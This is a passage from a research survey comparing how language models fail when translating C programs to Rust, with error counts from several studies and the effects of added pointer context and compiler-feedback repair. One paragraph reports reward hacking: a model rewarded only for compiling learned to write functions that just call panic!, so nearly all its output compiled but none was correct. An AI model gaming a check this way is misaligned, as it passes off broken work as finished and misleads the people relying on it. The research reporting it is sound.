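The models in RustRepoTrans received a list of the functions and types they needed. Shiraishi and Shinagawa (2024) provided no such list in the first experiment of *Context-aware Code Segmentation for C-to-Rust Translation using Large Language Models*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro translated 20 C programs of 158 to 4,484 lines, one file at a time and in random order, and could revise code that failed to compile. Claude and GPT-4o produced compilable versions of the two smallest programs, but the translations of the larger programs did not compile.

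Imports and unresolved names made up a large part of the errors for all three models. When a definition was missing from the file, the models often guessed where to import it from and sometimes listed packages that don't exist. One of the failed imports was in Quadtree, the library from the earlier example. The compiler can report the borrow conflict in its `quadtree_insert` function only after resolving every name in that function.

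In *LLMigrate*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate three Linux kernel modules containing 51 functions. They translated called functions before their callers. After each translation, their tool compiles the function, searches for the definition of every unknown symbol and adds it. The model then gets up to three attempts to repair any remaining errors. People had to fix another 206 errors by hand, of which 158 were type errors and only 31 were missing imports.

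At least in these modules, types became the main problem once the tool had supplied most of the names. The type errors were concentrated in the in-memory file system module, ramfs, which had 140 of them. In the sorting module, 24 of the 34 errors were missing imports. "Type error" is used loosely here and includes undefined types and missing traits. The model had little influence on how data structures represent their pointers, because a rule-based program called bindgen generated the structures.

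### Small programs in one request

*SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) used six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to translate 2,653 C programs written as solutions to programming contest problems. About 80% of the programs have at most 100 lines, and most use few pointers or none. Each model received every program whole, so missing files can't explain the errors.

GPT-4o translated 54% of the programs correctly at the first attempt, and 21% of its translations did not compile. Compile errors made up a little under half of its failures, and the same was true of DeepSeek-V3. Both shares are far below the 92.3% in RustRepoTrans, although the target language is Rust in both studies. Much of that 92.3% probably comes from having to fit new code into an existing project, and less from Rust's strictness.

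Mismatched types (E0308) and missing traits (E0277) were the most widespread errors across the six models. Missing methods also persisted, making up 19% to 22% of the errors from Codestral and DeepSeek-Coder, two of the smaller models. Since these models had the complete program in their input, they must have either called methods that don't exist or called existing methods on values of the wrong type.

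Farrukh and colleagues also counted what was left after five rounds of repair. They tracked eight common codes, and two of these, E0499 and E0502, are borrow conflicts. Their share of the remaining errors differs sharply between models:

| Model | Remaining errors (eight codes) | Borrow conflicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 7 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 10 | 13% |
| Codestral | 117 | 15 | 13% |
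| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1,253 | 36 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1,086 | 31 | 3% |
| Llama 3 | 843 | 15 | 2% |

The best models left very few errors, and even among those, most were not borrow conflicts. But borrow conflicts made up a larger proportion of the errors for models that left few than for models that left many.

### When people write the signatures

The same pattern appears in *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of larger programs that use many more pointers. It contains 100 C projects from GitHub, with an average of 958 lines and 264 places where the code follows a pointer. For each project, one of four researchers spent about an hour and a half writing a Rust interface, which consists of the data types and the function signatures with empty bodies, and adapting the C tests to Rust. To check that the interfaces were workable, the team completed 20 of the projects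 themselves, and all the tests passed.

The model receives the C code, the interface and the tests, and must fill in the function bodies with safe Rust. A translation succeeds only if it keeps to the interface, compiles and passes every test. OpenAI's o1, the best model at a single attempt, succeeded on 15 of the 100 projects.

The interfaces specify many decisions about pointers, so the model doesn't have to make them. Of their 3,085 functions, 56% take references as parameters, and 30% use mutable references. For each of these functions, a person has already decided what it borrows and whether it may change the data.

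Khatry and colleagues grouped the compiler's error codes by hand and counted the projects in which each kind of error occurred. These are the percentages for a single attempt by six of the models:

| Model | Type mismatch | Borrowing | Missing name | Unfinished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 30 | 42 | 13 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 18 | 4 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 27 | 23 | 37 |
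| GPT-4o | 48 | 35 | 25 | 20 |
| o1-mini | 46 | 34 | 40 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 24 | 23 | 33 |

"Borrowing" covers violations of the rules on ownership, mutability and lifetimes. "Missing name" covers variables that don't exist or are out of scope. The table has no separate column for missing methods, so it can't be compared directly with the RustRepoTrans counts. One project can also appear in several columns.

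Borrow errors affected more projects than missing names did for every model in the table except o1-mini. For o1 and the two versions of Claude, which produced the most code that compiled, borrow errors were also more common than type mismatches.

The low figures for Claude 3.7 may be misleading because 44% of its projects contained unfinished code. Models often reached their output limit or wrote a comment instead of code, and missing code can't cause a borrow error. Liu and colleagues observed the same problem in GPT-4o, which left out substantial blocks in 1.67% of translations of C segments under 200 lines and in 47.4% when the segments had about 700 lines.

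The results for o1 suggest that wrong signatures are not the only cause of borrow errors. o1 had the C source and signatures written by people, but still made borrow errors in 42% of the projects. A correct signature doesn't specify how to write the body. The vector example from the beginning has no parameters and still fails to compile. Many C functions also change data while another pointer into it is in use, and the borrow checker will reject a line-by-line translation of them whatever the signature.

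The handwritten interfaces have flaws too. *&inator* (2026) presents a tool that derives Rust interfaces from C programs by analysis, and its results largely match the interfaces in CRUST-Bench. But CRUST-Bench's interface for leftpad, a small text library, leaves out one of the C function's parameters. Its interface for rbtree, a search tree, uses `Rc<RefCell<Node>>` for every parameter that was a pointer to a node in C. That type postpones borrow checks until run time, so a count of compile errors would not include some conflicts in rbtree.

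### What an error code hides

Pointer mistakes can produce error codes that have nothing to do with borrowing. The examples below use types from the earlier sections:

| Mistake about the pointer | Line that fails | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A growable array became a fixed one, `[u8; 64]` | `table.arr.push(b'a')` | E0599, no such method |
| The code ignores that `next` may be absent | `list.next.value` | E0609, no such field |
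| The caller lends a node to a function that takes ownership | `free_node(&node)` | E0308, mismatched types |
| The code changes a vector during a borrow | `scores.push(40)` | E0502, borrow conflict |

Only the last of these would count as a borrow error in the studies above, and the type mismatch in Yuan and colleagues' avl example would not count either.

Many type mismatches have nothing to do with pointers. For example, C treats any nonzero number as true, but Rust doesn't. Ou and colleagues describe a model that set `imap_connected_here` to 0 and then wrote `if imap_connected_here`, which causes E0308. The error code alone doesn't show what share of mismatches come from pointers.

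Counting error messages also gives some mistakes far more weight than others. If `arr` has the wrong type, every call to `push` on it produces another E0599. In RustRepoTrans, half of the samples that failed to compile had three errors or fewer, but one had 193. A few such samples can change the ranking of error codes. Khatry and colleagues avoid this by counting projects, but a project with a single borrow error then counts as much as one with fifty.

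Some errors also prevent the compiler from finding others. It looks up names before it checks types, and it runs the borrow checker on a function only if the function's types are correct. Here is the vector example again, with quotation marks around the new number:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
    let first = &scores[0];
    scores.push("40");
    println!("{first}");
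}
```

The compiler now reports only E0308, because `"40"` is text and the vector holds numbers. The borrow conflict is still there, but the compiler reports it only after someone removes the quotation marks. An unknown name has a similar effect. The compiler can't determine the missing item's type, so it doesn't report errors in how the code uses it.

Liu and colleagues tracked the compile errors in the kernel's math module as GPT-4o repaired its 18 functions. After one round, unknown names (E0425) had fallen from 30 to 9, while type mismatches had risen from 2 to 5. The missing names may have hidden some of the new mismatches, or the model may have introduced them during the repair, but the totals don't show which.

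Hidden errors would help explain why borrow conflicts make up a larger share of stronger models' errors. When a model gets names and types right, the borrow checker can examine more of its code. A weak model may write as many conflicts, or more, without the compiler reaching them. Borrow conflicts may also be harder to avoid than wrong names. Either way, the compiler's first batch of messages about a weak model's code probably understates the model's trouble with borrowing.

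### Counts for newer models

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on 20 of the more complex CRUST-Bench projects. The models translated one C file at a time and again had to use the handwritten interfaces. Without compiler feedback, 46.1% of the outputs from GPT 5.3 Codex contained compile errors, as did 51.8% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.5% of those from the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. These rates show that code from strong models still often failed to compile at the first attempt in mid-2026, but they are not comparable with the older CRUST-Bench results, which count whole projects and include the easier ones.

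The researchers also built a tool that checks a program as the model writes it and interrupts at the first mistake that later code cannot fix. At that point, the compiler's report contained 5.5 messages on average. When the model finished the file first, the average was 13.8, and some reports on translated files contained several hundred. Both averages include a second task, in which the models wrote small programs using recently changed software libraries.

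Type mismatches made up more than a third of the reports from unfinished files. The tool also caught borrow conflicts (E0502) and attempts to move a value out of borrowed data (E0507). By design, it ignores names that the model might still define further down, so these reports undercount missing names.

The study also allows a rough estimate of how common missing names were. The researchers measured how long their tool took to detect the first error in each of 961 files that failed to compile. Among the quarter with the longest delays, 90.5% involved unresolved names and imports or missing methods and functions. Such errors therefore made up at least about 23% of the total, even if none occurred in the other three quarters. The task with the changed libraries probably raises this figure, because it was designed to catch models using functions that no longer exist.

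### How much comes down to pointers

In RustRepoTrans, borrow errors make up at most about 13% of the error messages, which is the combined share of all codes outside the ten most common. Counting every type mismatch as a pointer mistake would raise the limit for pointer errors overall to about 21%. Some missing methods and fields may also come from wrong pointer types, but the annotators blamed most of the errors on functions and variables that the Rust project didn't have in the expected form, so missing names were clearly the bigger problem there.

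CRUST-Bench gave the models fixed interfaces and the C code. For the three strongest models, borrow errors affected 18% to 42% of projects, and missing names affected 4% to 23%. Pointers and borrowing therefore account for a substantial part of the failures there, even without counting any mismatches caused by pointers.

Unit-by-unit translation of C falls between the two. A tool like PtrTrans supplies the names, as both benchmarks do, but leaves the signatures to the model. The model must then make decisions about pointers that neither benchmark tests, so borrow errors and pointer-related mismatches could well be more common than in CRUST-Bench. Error counts can't show how many of these errors come from missing context, since o1 made borrow errors even when it was given the C code and the signatures. A better test is to give the same model more facts about the same pointers and see whether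 more of its code compiles.

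## Experiments that add context from the rest of the program

Yuan and colleagues ran such a test with PtrTrans, translating ten C projects twice with the same model and procedure, once with facts about each pointer in the request and once without. With GPT-4o, the facts raised the average compile rate from 89.3% to 98.3% and the share of functions that passed their tests from 59.5% to 81.6%. With two other models, the compile rate rose by less than three percentage points and the pass rate by more than twenty. In these projects, leaving out the pointer facts affected whether the code behaved correctly more than whether it compiled.

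### How PtrTrans collects facts about pointers

PtrTrans covers the pointers that connect one unit to another: function parameters, return values and the fields of data structures. It leaves pointers inside a single function to the model. An analysis program called SVF traces where addresses flow through the whole C project, keeping apart the different fields of a structure and the different callers of a function. For each pointer parameter, the tool then works out four things:

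| Fact | How the tool finds it |
|---|---|
| Points-to | It looks at the calls to the function and lists the pieces of memory that the argument may lead to |
| Alias | It compares the lists of two parameters. If they have an entry in common, the two pointers may overlap |
| Derivation | It checks whether a caller passes a structure together with something taken from one of its fields |
| Field access | It follows the pointer into the function, and into every function that receives it from there, and lists the fields they use |

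Tracking derivation catches conflicts that a test for shared memory would miss, though derivation may look like a special case of aliasing. In the quadtree example, `tree` and `root` lead to separate blocks of memory, so the alias test finds no overlap. They conflict only in Rust, where a borrow of the whole tree also covers the root.

The tool collects the lines of the project that use a given field of a data structure. For the field `arr` in libtree, these lines included the `realloc` call that showed that it was a growable array.

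### From facts to Rust types

Fixed rules turn this information into labels that correspond to Rust types. Under the first rule, a pointer owns its data if it receives memory from `malloc`, `calloc` or `realloc`, if the code frees the data through it, or if the program stores it in a structure that later frees it. Every other pointer is a borrow.

Owning pointers need no further labels. For a borrow, the tool looks for anything that writes to the data: a direct assignment such as `*p = 5` or `p->count++`, a call to a library function that fills memory, such as `strcpy` or `memset`, or a write through a second pointer after a type conversion has removed its `const`. Any such write makes the reference mutable.

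The tool handles lifetimes last. If a function may return either of two pointers it received, the tool marks the signature as needing a lifetime label, as in the earlier `longer` example. If the function returns a fixed piece of text or a static variable, the label is `'static`, which means the data stays valid for as long as the program runs. A structure that stores a borrowed pointer also gets a label.

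The rules have no category for data with several owners, for which a Rust programmer might use `Rc`. When a C program shares data this way, the rules still label each pointer to it as an owner or a borrower.

The tool puts the labels and facts into the request as short statements, such as `<tree, isA, Borrowed>`. When one parameter derives from another and only one of them needs to be mutable, the tool adds an instruction to restructure the parameters and names the fields that each one uses. For `insert_`, this comes close to telling the model to pass `key_free` by itself, so the experiment measures the effect of the facts and this advice together. The tool also includes the labels when it asks the model to repair a compile error.

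### What the facts changed

An ablation study removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. In the ablation that removed pointer facts, PtrTrans still translated functions before their callers, received the Rust signatures of the called functions and could make up to five repairs.

| Model | Compiled without facts | Compiled with facts | Equivalent without facts | Equivalent with facts |
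|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 98.3% | 59.5% | 81.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.0% | 97.7% | 62.3% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.8% | 96.5% | 63.8% | 89.1% |

These are averages over the ten projects, all of them small. The individual percentages imply 186 translated functions in total. With GPT-4o, the pointer facts let 16 more functions compile, seven of them in json.h, a library for reading JSON files. Three more compiled with Claude and four more with Gemini. The smallest project, bst, has five translated functions, so one failure there lowers the ten-project average by two points.

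The compile rate also counts a function as compiled unless it became a stub after five failed repairs, so a wrong pointer type that breaks the first attempt doesn't lower the rate if a later attempt succeeds. With the facts but without repair, GPT-4o's compile rate was only 66.0%. Yuan and colleagues did not test a version with neither the facts nor repair, so the effect of the facts on first attempts is unknown and could be much larger than nine points.

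The repairs also help explain why the pass rate suffers more than the compile rate. The model can usually find some change that removes a compile error, but that change may not preserve what the C code did. Without the facts, the models often kept raw pointers in data structures, even though the request prohibited them. Functions that manage memory, such as `buffer_resize`, then often failed, and so did functions that depended on them.

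Some of the gain in equivalence comes from counting the same mistake several times. In urlparser, where a mistake in one function can make ten others fail their tests, the facts raised Claude's pass rate from 15.8% to 89.5% and Gemini's to 94.7%. This project accounts for almost a third of each model's average gain. Without it, the average gains would still be about 18 points for Claude and 19 for Gemini, far more than the gains in compilation.

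### When the model has only half the facts

Yuan and colleagues also tested each kind of information by itself. In the next table, "usage" means what pointers point to and how the program uses them, and "labels" means the rules' results for ownership, mutability and lifetime. All figures are for GPT-4o.

| In the request | Compiled, average | Compiled, json.h | Equivalent, average | Equivalent, buffer |
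|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89.3% | 79.2% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
| Labels only | 84.6% | 52.1% | 52.9% | 20.0% |
| Usage only | 87.9% | 56.3% | 61.9% | 25.0% |
| Both | 98.3% | 93.8% | 81.6% | 75.0% |

Oddly, less code compiled with only labels or only usage information than with neither. Most of the drop comes from json.h, where the number of compiled functions fell from 38 of 48 to 25 or 27. Without json.h, the rates are 90.4% with neither, 88.2% with labels only and 91.4% with usage only, differences too small to mean much in projects of this size. One wrong choice in a data type that many functions share could explain the drop in json.h, because every function that uses the type would have to work around it, but the averages can't confirm this.

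The buffer project, a small library for handling text, shows how half the information can mislead a model. Its main structure has a field `char *data`, and one function allocates the memory for it:

```c
self->data = calloc(n + 1, 1);   /* room for n + 1 bytes */
```

GPT-4o chose a different Rust type for the field each time:

| In the request | Type of `data` | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | `Option<*mut u8>` | A raw pointer, with no owner |
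| Labels only | `Option<Box<u8>>` | Ownership of a single byte |
| Both | `Option<Box<[u8]>>` | Ownership of an array whose length the program sets when it runs |

Usage alone showed the model that the field held many bytes but not that the structure owned them, and a type mismatch appeared in `buffer_length`. Labels alone showed that the structure owned the data but not that there was more than one byte. Storing a byte in a `Box<u8>` and reading it back breaks no Rust rule, so the compiler accepts the type even though it has no room for a ten-character text.

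In both cases, 21 of the library's 22 translated functions compiled, the same number as with no pointer information. But the pass rate fell from 45% to 25% in one case and 20% in the other, a drop that can't be seen from the compile rate alone.

### Null pointers in bzip2

In the file compressor bzip2, the missing fact concerns where some pointers come from. The structure `EState` is the one mentioned earlier, with two arrays, `arr1` and `arr2`, and several pointers into them. The function `BZ2_bzCompressInit` sets up these pointers roughly as follows:

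```c
s->block = (UChar*)  s->arr2;
s->mtfv  = (UInt16*) s->arr1;
s->ptr   = (UInt32*) s->arr1;
```

When a model is given only the structure to translate, nothing in its input shows that `block` is another name for part of `arr2`. Flourine, one of the tools from Li and colleagues' user study, set these fields to null and left out the lines that fill them in. This mistake caused no compile error because a pointer field can legally be null. Later functions, such as `generate_mtf_values`, used the null pointers and produced wrong output. PtrTrans recorded the link between `block` and `arr2` before translation and initialised the field correctly.

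In Flourine's translation of bzip2, 65.6% of the functions compiled and 8.5% passed their tests. With PtrTrans, 88.0% compiled and 62.7% passed. The two tools differ in much more than their pointer facts, so these figures don't measure the effect of those facts alone. The `EState` mistake, however, is a clear example of a missing fact that changed the program's behaviour without stopping it from compiling.

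### A weak baseline and small projects

Flourine is a weak baseline. Its developers tested it on code fragments, and in the user study by Li and colleagues it produced no complete program that compiled. On the six largest projects that Yuan and colleagues translated, of 4,000 to 15,000 lines each, Flourine's average pass rate was 14.2%, compared with 67.9% for PtrTrans. Yuan and colleagues did not run the ablation on these projects, although facts from distant files should matter most in larger programs.

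The ablation's baseline is better, but still limited. Without pointer facts, the model sees one C function and the Rust code it depends on, and not the function's callers. The ten projects have between 154 and 3,860 lines, short enough to include the whole C program in every request, but the study did not test this. If it worked as well as adding pointer facts, the benefit would come from seeing the callers in any form, and the elaborate analysis would be unnecessary. The study also reports only one result per setting, with the models' randomness set as low as possible, so it gives no estimate of how much the figures would vary between runs.

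Functions with many pointers remained difficult to translate even with all the added information. PtrTrans correctly translated 92.2% of functions with at most four pointers, 50.0% of those with 10 to 14, and 57.1% of those with 20 or more. Functions with many pointers also tend to be long, so length may be part of the reason.

### Signatures and definitions already in Rust

The baseline in the PtrTrans experiment already included one useful kind of context, the Rust signatures of the functions that a unit calls. Hong and Ryu (2024), in *Type-migrating C-to-Rust translation using a large language model*, started without even that. One of their examples is a C function for division:

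```c
int div(int n, int d, int *q);

int q;
if (div(10, 3, &q) == 0) { /* use q */ }
```

The return value 0 means that the division worked. As with the rounding function earlier, a good Rust version returns `Option<i32>` instead of writing its result through a pointer. A model that later translates the caller has to know this, because the call no longer passes a pointer and the comparison with 0 no longer makes sense:

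```rust
if let Some(q) = div(10, 3) { /* use q */ }
```

Hong and Ryu built a tool, Tymcrat, that gives the model these signatures. The tool also has the model propose several Rust signatures for each function, translates the function with each one, and keeps the most natural result. It then sends compile errors back to the model for correction. On 39 GNU programs, the tool's output had 71.5% fewer type errors than a plain request to translate each function, and 63.5% more C types had become Rust types. These figures reflect all three techniques together, so they don't isolate the effect of the supplied signatures. Proposing several signatures also adds no evidence about a function's callers, because the model still chooses among them before any caller exists in Rust.

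Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, compared several amounts of context more directly. They took 145 functions from two projects that exist in both C and Rust. For each function, their tool lists everything that the C code uses, searches the Rust project for the closest counterpart of each item, and adds these definitions to the request. The table gives the results for one of the five models they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters:

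| Context in the request | Compiled | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 4.8% |
| Five pieces of Rust code found by a similarity search | 17.9% | 8.3% |
| The complete C and Rust files around the function | 37.9% | 26.2% |
| Matched definitions, without repair | 42.8% | 33.8% |
| Matched definitions, with repair | 57.2% | 41.4% |

Adding context made a large difference, but selecting it carefully added much less. Compared with including the two files, using the matched definitions without repair changed the compile rate by between −2.0 and +9.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

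The experiment provides little evidence about pointers in particular, because the Rust definitions, which come from a finished, human-written project, supply the names of functions and types as well as their pointer types. Missing names were by far the most common problem in the similar tasks of RustRepoTrans, so supplying them may account for much of the improvement.

Feng and colleagues also kept the context fixed and changed the model. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on translation and error repair, using feedback from the compiler and tests. Its compile rate rose from 47.6% to 60.7%, higher than that of the 32-billion-parameter version without this training. Missing context was therefore only part of the smaller model's difficulty. When the researchers rewarded the model only for code that compiled, 97.9% of its output compiled but none of it was correct.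 The model had learned to write trivial functions, such as ones that only call `panic!`, which stops the program.

### Project skeletons and simpler C

The tool EvoC2Rust first builds a Rust skeleton of the whole project and then has a model fill in the code, so all functions can follow the same interfaces from the start. *SpeC2Rust* reports that EvoC2Rust, using GPT-5.4, produced no compilable translation of any of its eight test projects, and the ENCRUST paper found the same for seven programs. Both papers present competing tools, whose developers had little reason to get the best results from EvoC2Rust. Even so, a plausible reason for the failures is that a skeleton following the C project's layout makes the signatures consistent, but the right type for each pointer still has to be chosen before the function bodies exist.

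Dehghan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*, leave the signatures in their skeleton incomplete. Their tool, Rustine, writes each function's original C signature into the Rust file as a comment, and the model completes the Rust signature when it translates the function. The researchers also change the C code before the model receives it. In C, a program can step through an array by moving a pointer, which safe Rust references can't do. Rustine replaces the moving pointer with a fixed one and a counter, as in this line from genann, a small neural network library:

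```c
sum += *w++ * i[k];          /* before */

sum += w[w_idx] * i[k];      /* after */
w_idx += 1;
```

The second version has an obvious counterpart in safe Rust. Across 23 C programs, such changes reduced the number of operations that move or compare pointers from 452 to 14. Rustine also adds `const` to every parameter that a function never modifies. PtrTrans includes this fact, among others, in its requests, but Rustine puts it in the C code, in a form that appears in many of the programs the model was trained on.

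With two DeepSeek models, all 23 translations compiled, at an average cost of $0.48 per project. The programs range from 27 to 13,200 lines. The translations passed 87% of about 1.2 million test assertions (single checks of a result). Two programs, lodepng and genann, contain 98.7% of the assertions, so the pass rate mainly describes them. The tests for bzip2 cover only 6% of its lines, and two other programs have no usable tests. The compile result is more impressive, but it reflects the combined effect of the simplified C, the skeleton, descriptions of library functions, worked examples of error repair and up to ten attempts per round. A comparison with other tools can't isolate the context's contribution because those tools also used different models.

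### Checking types against real values

A tool can also test the model's choice of type before translating any code that depends on that type. Zhang, David and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models*, did this for programs in Go, a language that frees memory automatically. Their tool, Oxidizer, runs the original program's tests and records each function's inputs and outputs. It converts each value to JSON, a common text format, loads it into the new Rust type and converts it back. If this changes the value, the model has to choose another type.

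In their example, a Go structure has a list of numbers that may be missing. The model translated the list as `Vec<i32>`, which can be empty but not missing. This compiled, but the function that checked whether the list was missing no longer had anything to check, and the model made it test whether all the numbers differed from zero. The tool's check rejects `Vec<i32>` immediately, and the model uses `Option<Vec<i32>>` instead.

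Zhang and colleagues translated eight Go projects with Claude 3 Sonnet, with and without this check, keeping the rest of the tool the same. The average compile rate was 98% both times. With the check, 73% of functions behaved like the originals, compared with 62% without it. Almost half of the difference comes from gonameparts, a project with only 15 functions, and the check changed nothing in two of the eight projects. Still, the result resembles the one from PtrTrans in that better types mainly improved behaviour, since nearly all the code already compiled.

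Such a check, applied to C, would have rejected the `Box<u8>` in the buffer library because a longer text would not have fit in it. But it could not determine ownership, because JSON stores only the data. A value looks the same whether a pointer owns or borrows it, and two pointers to one object become two separate copies.

Oxidizer's failures also show that correct signatures aren't always enough. In ach, a library for bank transfers, 17 functions never compiled, although their signatures had passed the check. In 53% of the failures, the model had followed the Go code too closely. In a typical example, the code passes `x` to a function and then copies one of `x`'s fields. In Rust, the call may move `x`, so the copy has to come first, and the model had all the information it needed to get this order right.

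### Written specifications

The remaining experiments describe the program in ordinary language. In *SpeC2Rust*, GPT-5.4 divides a C project into modules and writes three documents for each: what the Rust code must do, how to organise it and which steps to take. The model then translates mainly from these documents, looking up pieces of the C code as needed. Other parts of the tool keep a list of the Rust types and functions that already exist.

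| Version | Projects that compile | Tests passed, average |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tool | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Without specifications | 7 of 8 | 25.0% |
| Without the division into modules | 5 of 8 | 12.3% |

Without the specifications, one project failed to build and most no longer behaved correctly. The tool repaired errors in all three versions, but it also uses the specifications during repair, so they may have helped more at that stage than in the first translation. The test suites are also small, with four tests or fewer in three of the eight projects.

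One of these is `pwd`, a Unix program that prints the name of the current directory. If the operating system's function for this fails, the C code falls back on climbing up the directories to the root and piecing the name together. SmartC2Rust, a tool that doesn't use specifications, replaced all this with a call to Rust's standard function. The result passed both tests but lacked the fallback, which the version based on specifications kept.

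*Beyond Source Code* (Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications separately from the C code. For 300 short C programs from a collection of programming exercises, the model received the code, a specification that a model had written from the code, or both. These are the results of the first attempt, before any repair. The remaining programs crashed or ran out of time.

| Model | Input | Did not compile | Wrong output | Passed |
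|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 146 | 8 | 103 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Specification | 99 | 125 | 45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Both | 122 | 20 | 112 |
| GPT-5.2 | Code | 4 | 7 | 282 |
| GPT-5.2 | Specification | 4 | 15 | 274 |
| GPT-5.2 | Both | 2 | 9 | 281 |

Working from a specification prevented about a third of GPT-4o-mini's compile failures but produced many more wrong answers. GPT-5.2 had almost no compile failures to prevent. Its specifications were also better, because the researchers had a model write a new C program from each one and corrected the specification if that program failed the tests. They used the same tests to judge the Rust translations, which may inflate the results that depend on specifications.

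The specifications had a clearer effect on style. GPT-5.2's translations contained 82 unsafe blocks when it worked from the code alone, 22 when it had both the code and the specification, and 14 when it had only the specification. Without the C code to imitate, the model usually replaced handwritten algorithms with functions from Rust's standard library. However, producing a specification and a translation cost about four times as much as translating from the code alone, mostly because of the extra testing.

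The study can't show whether specifications would help with difficult pointers, because the programs are short and self-contained and the researchers deliberately left ownership, aliasing and lifetimes out of the specifications. They had asked for descriptions of what each program does, not how it does it, but even simple programs needed more detail than that. For example, the first specification for a program that approximates a cube root mentioned an iterative method and when to stop, but left out the starting value and the exact formula. The Rust version started from a different guess and printed different numbers. To correct this, the specification had to include the starting value, the formula and the order of the steps.

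## Experiments that feed compiler errors back to the model

Most of the tools described so far give the model its compile errors and ask it to fix them. This repair loop takes little effort because the compiler runs in seconds and its messages are precise. With enough rounds, strong models get nearly all their translated files to compile. Many of those files still behave differently from the C program, and in some cases the repair itself caused the difference.

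### What the compiler's message leaves open

A Rust error message contains a code, the line at fault and usually an explanation of the rule it breaks. The model needs little else to fix a misspelt variable or a missing import. But when two pieces of code treat a pointer inconsistently, the message describes only the inconsistency, and the model has to work out which piece is wrong.

The failed repair in avl that Yuan and colleagues describe began with such a mismatch. The model changed the parameter of `height` from `Option<&Node>` to `Option<&Box<Node>>` to suit one call, and other callers then failed to compile. A caller that has only a `&Node` can't supply a `&Box<Node>`, because it has no box to refer to. The model could change that caller's parameter, which moves the problem one level up, or change `height` back, which restores the first error. When the request also contained ownership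 labels for both functions, the model left `height` unchanged and corrected the call.

A similar mismatch in Quadtree shows how much can depend on the choice. Before inserting a point, `quadtree_insert` calls `node_contains_` to check whether the point lies inside the root's area. The call passed `tree.root`, an `Option<Box<Node>>`, but the function expected an `Option<&Node>`. There are at least three ways to make the types agree:

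| Edit | Effect on the program |
|---|---|
| Pass `tree.root.as_deref()` | The function borrows the root for the duration of the check |
| Make `node_contains_` accept an `Option<Box<Node>>` | The function takes ownership of the root and frees it after the check |
| Make the field `root` an `Option<&Node>` | The tree no longer owns its nodes, so other code has to keep them alive |

PtrTrans, with its labels, made the first edit. Yuan and colleagues give the other two as examples of what a model may do with only the error message. The second would cause another error, E0507, because the code has only borrowed the tree and can't move the root out of it. A model could remove that error with `tree.root.take()`, which compiles but empties the tree. The compiler sometimes suggests an edit, but it has no information about what the C program did.

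The ablation study of PtrTrans allows a comparison between repair and pointer facts. These are GPT-4o's averages over the same ten projects as before:

| Version of the tool | Compiled | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer facts, no repair | 66.0% | 50.8% |
| Repair, no pointer facts | 89.3% | 59.5% |
| Both | 98.3% | 81.6% |

Repair raised the compile rate more than the facts did. But without the facts, only about two-thirds of the functions that compiled passed their tests, compared with about three-quarters in the version without repair. The three-quarters figure is probably too low, because functions that don't compile make their callers fail too, and the version without repair had more functions that didn't compile.

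Functions that needed more repairs were also less likely to be correct. With the complete tool, 84.0% of functions that needed at most one round of repair passed their tests, compared with 61.5% of those that needed two and 40.0% of those that needed three. The pass rate rises to 71.4% for four rounds and drops to zero for five, so these groups are probably small. Difficult functions need more repairs in any case, and the study can't separate the effect of difficulty from damage done by the repairs.

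### CRUST-Bench before and after repair

Khatry and colleagues tested two kinds of feedback on the 100 projects in CRUST-Bench, where people had written the signatures. In the first, the model received only the compiler's messages. In the second, it also received information about failed tests. Both allowed three rounds. The table shows how many projects compiled and how many passed all their tests, first without feedback, then with compiler errors only, then with failed tests as well:

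| Model | Compiled: none / compiler / tests too | Passed: none / compiler / tests too |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 32 / 69 / 54 | 15 / 28 / 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26 / 54 / 49 | 13 / 23 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 / 49 / 38 | 11 / 21 / 24 |
| o1-mini | 19 / 47 / 27 | 9 / 16 / 21 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 52 / 42 | 7 / 18 / 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 / 35 / 30 | 3 / 11 / 14 |

For most of these models, compiler feedback more than doubled the number of projects that compiled. Together, the six models gained 174 compiling projects but only 59 that passed their tests, or about one in three. Of the projects that compiled without feedback, 44% passed. The projects that needed feedback may have been harder, but a project that compiles after repair often still has mistakes.

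Giving the model information about failed tests again raised the number of correct projects but lowered the number that compiled. For o1, nine more projects passed and 15 fewer compiled. Khatry and colleagues attribute the drop to larger changes in the code. A model can often fix a compile error by editing a single line, but to fix a wrong result it may have to rewrite how a function works, which can introduce new borrow conflicts and type mismatches. Some projects still had these errors after three rounds.

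Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly since then. A revision of the paper that adds OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 reports scores of 32% to 48% for the strongest models with repair. GPT-5 built 92 of the 100 projects but passed the tests of only 43, or 70 with test feedback. This gap suggests that compile errors were no longer the main obstacle for a model of that strength. Small models still had trouble both compiling projects and passing their tests. The best version of Feng and colleagues' tool, which runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, compiled 27 projects and passed the tests of five.

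Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that by mid-2026, two of the strongest models, GPT 5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.8, could solve around 80 of the benchmark's 100 projects without compiler messages. The researchers used the remaining 20 to test a different kind of feedback.

### Checking code while the model writes it

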